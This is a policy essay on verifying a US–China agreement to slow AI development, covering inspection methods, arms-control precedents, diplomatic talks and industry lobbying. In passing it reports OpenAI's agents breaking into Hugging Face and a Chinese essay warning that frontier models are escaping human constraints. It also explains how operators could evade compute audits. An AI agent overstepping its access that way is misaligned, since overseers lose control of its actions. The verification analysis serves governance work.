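With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of records, however much traffic there is. If the operator misreports only 0.01 per cent, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and the inspector needs ten times as many checks to bring it back to 96 per cent. If all records represent equal amounts of work, misreporting 0.1 per cent of them at a site with 100,000 H100s means misreporting the work of 100 chips running full time.

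The design also protects the operator, because a passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspector. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but they do not stop the work itself, and they fail if someone has installed a hidden cable or radio.

Re-running work is also difficult because AI chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, and an operator could hide information in the differences. Inspectors could instead add up all the work they have verified and compare it with what the chips could have done, but Scher and Thiergart show how this can mislead. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations may use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could pass off secret training as this repetition.

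Inspectors can also slow training by restricting the connections between chips, since training requires far more communication than running a finished model. If a connection carried 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours at one byte per parameter. A developer could reduce the delay by compressing the updates or sending them less often.

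Chips that recorded the operations they performed would make much of this unnecessary. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie and colleagues describe a separate processor that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total number of operations used to produce a finished model, wherever the developer had trained it. This would deal with split runs if every chip involved had the processor.

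The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the chip's internal software. A secure version has to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and state backing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique can give enough assurance against such a capable opponent. Governments would also worry about back doors in a chip designed by a rival.

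### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published an alternative called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A's six authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the plan has the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

Plan A controls chips much as the MIRI draft does, by tracking production and moving existing chips into data centres that each side can audit. But until 2035 it lets development continue under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they chose to limit computing operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

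Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That is far more than the 78 per cent Epoch AI traced from public information. Governments could demand customer records that researchers cannot see, but those records are least reliable for smuggled chips. If about a million of these are in China, as SemiAnalysis's figures imply, they alone are about 5 per cent of the world total. Beijing could declare them, but otherwise Nvidia's sales records would be little help in finding them.

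Even 1.5 per cent of the current stock is about 300,000 chips. If they were all as fast as H100s and worked together, they could perform 10^26 operations in four days. Secret training would therefore remain possible, so Plan A relies on a secret project being too small to overtake the open one. Plan A estimates that overtaking it would take more than a decade. Gan's square-root rule gives this some support, because it implies that a project with 1.5 per cent of the compute would do its own research about 12 per cent as fast as one with all of it.

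Plan A would make research transparent, which could let a secret project go faster by copying it. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* welcomes transparency because people could learn which kinds of research are dangerous and stop doing them. The MIRI draft tries to stop the same research altogether. Transparency makes banned work easier to notice but gives a secret project better methods. A ban slows that project only if governments can enforce it.

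Both plans exempt phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for an H100 because of delays and limited memory. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary computers are not a threat yet, but expect they would become one if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. He notes that its authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance that an agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. The agreement would have to last eleven years, from 2029 until the restart in 2040, so by their own estimate it has only about an even chance of lasting that long without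 serious impairment.

### Readiness, cost and secrets

Estimates of when verification technology will be ready range from one year to eight. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres will take one to two years. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Ansari cites estimates that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

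Much of this disagreement comes from discussing different equipment. Engineers can add network taps to a working data centre, whereas a new chip must be designed, manufactured and sold. Scher and colleagues hope to shorten the wait by adding mechanisms to existing chips, which they think could take one or two years once the technology exists. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

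By mid-2026 engineers had begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the field is still small. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop to plan the work.

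A treaty wouldn't have to wait for better verification technology, because inspectors can already confirm that a data centre is switched off. At least for sites that inspectors know about, better technology would affect how many chips can stay on more than whether an agreement is possible.

Network taps look cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its value, and taps on its internal connections between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. These figures exclude inspectors' salaries and any loss of speed. The internal network carries so much data that inspectors would probably have to sample it.

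Governments may worry more about their secrets. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's staff could examine all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 operations, but not take copies away. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a less intrusive arrangement in which a sealed facility examines the sampled data and releases only an answer in an agreed form. The inspecting country has to trust the facility to report accurately, and the inspected country has to trust it not to leak.

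Limiting the speed of the facility's outgoing connection protects a model's weights better than it protects training methods. At 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a page of text describing a better training method would take less than half a minute.

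## Arms control precedents and the US–China talks

The American and Soviet governments faced the same conflict between inspection and secrecy. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders rejected inspections on their territory as a cover for spying, so the two countries' first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered only what satellites could count. Satellite images could show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement froze the number of launchers, but both countries kept adding warheads. A cap on chips could similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms.

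### Inspectors at the missile factory

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and for 13 years each could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so American inspectors could X-ray canisters as they left.

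American officials disliked inspection too. In August 1987 they dropped their demand for the right to inspect anywhere at any time, partly to keep Soviet inspectors out of sensitive American sites.

The treaty shows that enemies can inspect each other's secret industries, but missiles were easier to control than AI. They were large and had no civilian use, and factories made them for governments, so there was no commercial race to slow. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few missiles, and both could tolerate slow enforcement. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty five years later, a delay far longer than any response window in Gan's model.

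Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, add that disarmament normally saves money. A government that stops building missiles can spend more on schools and hospitals, whereas one that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. They conclude that AI disarmament is a "nonstarter". Their argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a slowdown of a year or two, which would only delay most of these benefits.

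### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected that the anthrax had come from the laboratory, but they had no right to visit the site, and Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.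 Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

AI resembles biology more than missiles. A fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax, and a data centre can train a medical model or one used as a weapon. Companies in both industries also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching cheats.

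The United States survived nearly two decades of Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention because germ weapons were unlikely to decide a war against a country with nuclear weapons. A secret AI programme that reached superintelligence could be decisive, so governments could not rely on a defector to reveal it years later.

### How the Montreal Protocol reached companies

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to stop almost all production by 1996. The protocol bound states, which used national law to impose the limits on competing chemical companies.

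DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years. It expected replacements to cost more, so it had little reason to sell them while rivals could sell cheap CFCs. American producers also feared that the United States would restrict them but not their European competitors. An international limit removed that fear and created a market for the substitutes, which favoured companies with good research laboratories. In 1986 an American industry group that included DuPont backed international limits.

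Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the Montreal Protocol, and later to stop selling to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits turned what might have been a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A country loses little by staying out when few others have joined, but does better to join once most of its trading partners have. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

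The United States needed less persuading to join the Montreal Protocol than it would to join an agreement on AI. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone. By contrast, a country that slows its AI development alone may lose the interstate race.

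AI companies also have no equivalent of a CFC substitute. A customer who wants the most capable model will not accept a less capable one, although cheap methods of making a strong model safe would partly serve as a substitute. Governments could copy the trade limits by denying chips, cloud services and customers to companies from countries that refuse to join. This would put less pressure on China than on most other countries, because China is building its own chip industry and has a large home market.

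The protocol also had an unusual advantage in detection, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, where anyone can measure them. Secret AI training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and punished offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. The government could enforce the ban once outsiders had found the problem, but by then some companies had been breaking the rules for years.

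### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though doing so would often give them the same balance of power at lower cost. They argue that monitoring lets each country check that the other is complying, but also shows it where the other is weak. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough not to invite an attack.

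They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, the United States used UN weapons inspections to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' sites in December 1998. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had few weapons to hide.

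Gan's paused AI race has a similar structure, since monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating but not so burdensome that either country rejects it. One burden is exposure to attack, so a government that feared sabotage might refuse inspections that seemed inexpensive.

Threats of sabotage make the trade-off worse. If each country plans to deter a breakout by threatening to wreck the other's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, listing those data centres to reassure a rival also shows it what to attack. Inspectors could also learn a rival's training methods and bring them back to their own country. Sealed facilities that release only the information both sides have agreed to share would reduce both dangers, and Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that such inventions matter more to a treaty than goodwill does.

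Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to civilian technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that arms control is hardest when military uses look like civilian ones and the technology is used throughout the economy. Under these conditions, both of which apply to AI, inspectors need extensive access to find a violation, and almost everything they see is valuable to somebody.

### Two years of talks

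American and Chinese officials have negotiated about AI since 2024 without agreeing to inspect anything.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks devoted to AI | Joint statement or date for another round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Shared position that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI guardrails | Signed agreement |
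| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Definition of an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Reported agreement on guardrails and military decisions | Mention of either in China's official account |

In Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. Six months later in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment probably required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. It did not affect how fast anyone developed AI.

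Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much to expect from the new dialogue channels the leaders had announced. Fudan University was more hopeful, judging that the visit had helped make the two governments' discussion of AI more practical.

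Xi's return visit in September produced firmer results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight. The two governments would hold an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

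Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a foreign attack. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that does not appear in Xinhua's list. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups mainly because they could keep disputes from escalating.

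### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. During the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

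China's official account does not mention joint guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributes this only to Xi and reports no comments by Trump on AI. The two versions are compatible if "guardrails" means further talks, but less so if it means limits on what companies may build.

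US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a more specific agreement on military AI but described it in two ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require a person to take part every time a drone picked a target, while the second would let software pick the targets once a general had ordered an offensive.

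Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Without agreed written terms, the two governments may not have promised the same thing, so neither could easily show that the other had broken its word.

Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week. A limit on who fires a weapon does not require either country to slow down, which helps explain why both could accept it. The leaders have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

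### What Chinese official sources say

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an unusually blunt essay on AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. It argues that no country can manage such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter extract on 27 November.

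Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and notes that it does not call for slower development.

Earlier Chinese statements suggest that the essay was not isolated. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on the same website, said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real danger. It blamed America's market-led approach for neglecting safety, but argued against refusing to develop AI. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that China's safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing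 for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, governments that fear losing control are more willing to pause, so it matters whether Beijing means these warnings. Published essays are imperfect evidence of what leaders believe, and a government that is behind gains from persuading the one ahead to be careful. But Beijing has also been warning its own officials and companies, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to deceive Washington.

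Chinese developers seem less worried. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

The *Qiushi* essay blames mistrust between the great powers partly on "certain countries" that repeatedly impose export controls. It says this mistrust has held back work on military AI and joint risk assessment. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

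### A ladder of agreements

Amodei also suggests starting with what is easiest, but his starting point is more directly related to the danger. He would have democratic governments seek whatever agreements they can with authoritarian ones, without waiting for companies to finish the earlier steps of his plan.

| Possible agreement | What each country would need to check | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
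| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Whether anyone is putting AI to the banned use | Almost none |
| Shared testing | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Small, unless a bad result delays a model |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How companies use unreleased models | Large, if both countries enforce it |

Either government would give up little by honoring a ban on using AI to design new diseases, even if the other cheated, because an epidemic would hurt both countries. Shared testing would be harder, but officials would learn something useful for a later treaty because the two countries would have to agree on which AI abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Cooperation on disaster relief, as *Qiushi* proposes, might build trust, but officials would learn little from it about how to inspect a laboratory.

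Only the speed limit would do much to slow the interstate race, and it is the hardest agreement to verify. American officials would need to know how DeepSeek's engineers use a model that nobody outside the company has seen, and Chinese officials would need to know the same about Anthropic. Success with the easier agreements would not solve this verification problem.

Progressing from simple agreements to inspections also takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963 and first admitted inspectors under the INF Treaty in 1988. That took 25 years, whereas AI takeoff lasts 18 months in Gan's baseline scenario.

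The strict export controls that Amodei wants could also give the United States room to negotiate and time to react to cheating. *Qiushi* presents the same controls as a cause of the mistrust that prevents agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The controls could have both effects, since China may have more reason to negotiate when chips are scarce but less reason to believe that Washington would keep a bargain. An offer to relax some controls in return for inspections would test which effect is stronger, but neither government has announced one.

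### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose removing the advantage of winning the race instead of limiting its speed. A finished model is software, so the leader can copy it for its rival at almost no cost. If the United States and China always had the same best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. But a country might promise to share its best model and then hand over an inferior version.

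They therefore propose that the two governments jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by merging OpenAI and DeepSeek into an "OpenSeek". It would hire leading researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. It would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a government that cannot run many copies. Without a rival to beat, the laboratory could take more care over safety.

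The plan addresses the gain from winning, which most treaty proposals do not. But it reassures both sides only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other project. Each government could also use what its researchers learned there in a secret programme at home. Equal rivals have no warning time in Gan's model, so the governments would still need to find hidden chips.

An equal division of compute would also require a large concession from the United States. If the United States held 75 per cent of the compute that runs models and China held 15 per cent, the same shares as in the public count from March 2025, the United States would have to hand over 40 per cent of its own.

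The commercial race could also continue outside the joint laboratory. Google, Anthropic and Moonshot AI would still have customers and investors, and either the laboratory would have to outspend them or the governments would have to restrain them. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. A laboratory that had to exceed that much private investment might speed up AI development overall.

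### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree to anything enforceable under present conditions. The United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own industry if it wants to. China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes, which is a version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Chatham House therefore thinks that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become politically harder than cooperating.

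The Cold War offers some evidence that a crisis can lead rivals to agree. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The AI incident channel likewise came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though the summit was already due and the attack may not have been the reason.

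The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Diplomats signed it before scientists had firm proof that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, although news of the hole had alarmed the public. Formal negotiations took about nine months, so governments can write a treaty quickly when they want one. In Gan's baseline, however, the second half of takeoff lasts about three months. A crisis at that stage would leave no time to develop inspection methods, and governments that wanted to use the crisis to reach an agreement would need equipment and a draft text ready.

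Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that this focus on two rivals misses cooperation elsewhere. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union, and found them converging on goals such as accountability and data protection, though with different rules. These goals concern how people should use AI and do not limit how fast frontier developers improve it. Turbov's idea of "functional equivalence" could still help in a treaty, because the United States and China would not need identical laws if each could confirm that the other's had the same effect.

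### Making companies comply

A treaty binds governments and affects companies only through domestic law. If each government enforced the same limit, OpenAI would know that DeepSeek faced it too, an assurance that no American licence or antitrust exemption can provide. The treaty would then slow both races. Companies that expected strict rules at home might even lobby for such a treaty, as the American CFC industry did.

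The United States can already stop a company from selling a model, as it showed in June when it forced Anthropic's newest models off the market. But it has no law that limits how fast a company may improve a model in private. Congress would need to pass something like the growth limits in the SAFE AI draft before the president could promise Beijing that American developers would comply with such limits. China's government has more direct control over its companies, but the CFC factories and the trade in smuggled chips show gaps in that control.

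Chatham House also questions whether governments know enough to supervise frontier developers. It notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

A treaty that both governments wanted to keep could still collapse if either had weak control over its own companies. If American inspectors found a forbidden training run in Hangzhou, they could not easily tell whether a company had hidden it from Beijing or Beijing had ordered it. A cautious American government would assume Beijing was responsible and restart its own programme.

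The Chemical Weapons Convention has dealt with part of this problem since 1997. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 that requires American companies to admit them. Chemical companies could accept inspections fairly easily because they did not sell nerve gas, whereas an AI company would have to open to inspectors the research its market value depends on.

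## How each race drives the other

Governments that signed an AI treaty would have to restrain companies they have so far encouraged to move fast. In Washington, the usual argument for speed is competition with China, and that argument has often come from AI companies.

### China as an argument against regulation

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed American officials. Companies soon used that alarm to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, in trouble over his company's handling of users' data, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. When a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple opposed antitrust bills in the House in 2021, it listed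 harm to American technology leadership as a key risk, according to Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, calls this use of the argument cynical and cites a Biden executive order that treated competition at home as the best way to serve the national interest.

Opponents of AI safety regulation then made the same argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons, and a year later he signed SB 53, another AI safety bill.

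OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy. Transformer found that OpenAI tied every proposal to the rivalry, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. The administration opened its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, by declaring a race for "global dominance". It promised to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI for the government. OpenAI and the administration wanted similar things, but this does not show that one persuaded the other, since several of Trump's AI advisers came from Silicon Valley companies and investment firms and may have held these views already.

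The argument has been less effective against state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a campaign fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026 Axios still listed the conflict between federal and state law as one of three fights shaping the race with China. Yet the three main proposals before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.

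Whether regulation would give China the lead depends on the regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, against a tenfold advantage in compute. Even if the advantage is only fivefold, as in the public count from March 2025, a setback that small would hardly matter. The estimate does not cover rules that would delay American models by months. The argument that regulation helps China is therefore weak against testing and disclosure rules, which companies have most often used it to oppose, and much stronger against a long slowdown by one country.

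### Public money and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Rivalry with China also brings companies government contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that over roughly the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Both had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China.

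These contracts matter to the companies that win them, but they are too small to determine how fast frontier AI develops. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that American AI companies would spend more than $700 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026 combined. The Pentagon's entire 2024 budget request for AI equals about two days of that spending.

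A government can also pressure a company that refuses military work. Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

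The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential.

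Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the administration barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

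| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was unlawfully punishing a critic | Hegseth had ample support for finding a security risk |

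The two courts applied different laws, so they could reach different results, but they also viewed the same facts differently. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. At the Washington hearing in May, two of the three judges thought a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A month earlier, that court had refused to suspend the label after weighing the risk of financial harm to one company against the Pentagon's need for AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

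The Washington ruling still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

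The dispute was about how the Pentagon may use a model, so it offers little evidence about how fast companies develop new ones. It does show how the commercial race strengthens a government that wants military AI. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because its rivals were ready to take the work. Anthropic could afford the loss too, at least in hindsight, since the $200 million was less than two days of its sales at the rate it had reached by the summer. The ban on dealing with contractors was more dangerous. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and a smaller company might have given in under that pressure.

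### How companies carry the frontier abroad

A frontier developer makes money by letting customers use its models, and those customers can include rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for distillation. Anthropic says a Chinese state-owned outlet called this copying the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. According to *2028*, the laboratories also use American models as tools in their own research.

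Anthropic wants the government to punish copying by its competitors, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice, but nobody has published a measure of how much Chinese progress copying accounts for.

A company can slow the copying by limiting who can use its models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the company stopped serving businesses majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions in September 2025, wherever those businesses operate. He said no other frontier developer had done this. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But a developer that holds back its best model may lose customers to American rivals. Competition at home therefore pushes companies to release models early and widely, which shortens the national lead the government wants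 to protect.

Publication spreads methods in both directions. American developers can read DeepSeek's papers, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to give models away. They are short of chips and capital, as Chan told a House committee in April 2026, so they would struggle to serve customers worldwide, whereas customers who download a model supply the computers themselves. Downloading also reassures foreign businesses that do not want to send data to China, and a free model can win users from better-known American brands. The developer can then sell hosting or support. In *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance*, Scott (2025) adds the political motive of relying less on American technology.

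If Chinese companies release their models' weights mainly for commercial reasons, they are likely to stop when they can earn more by keeping the models closed. Anthropic reported in May that several were already keeping their best models to themselves, though Moonshot AI has continued to release the weights of its Kimi models.

### How companies shape what governments want

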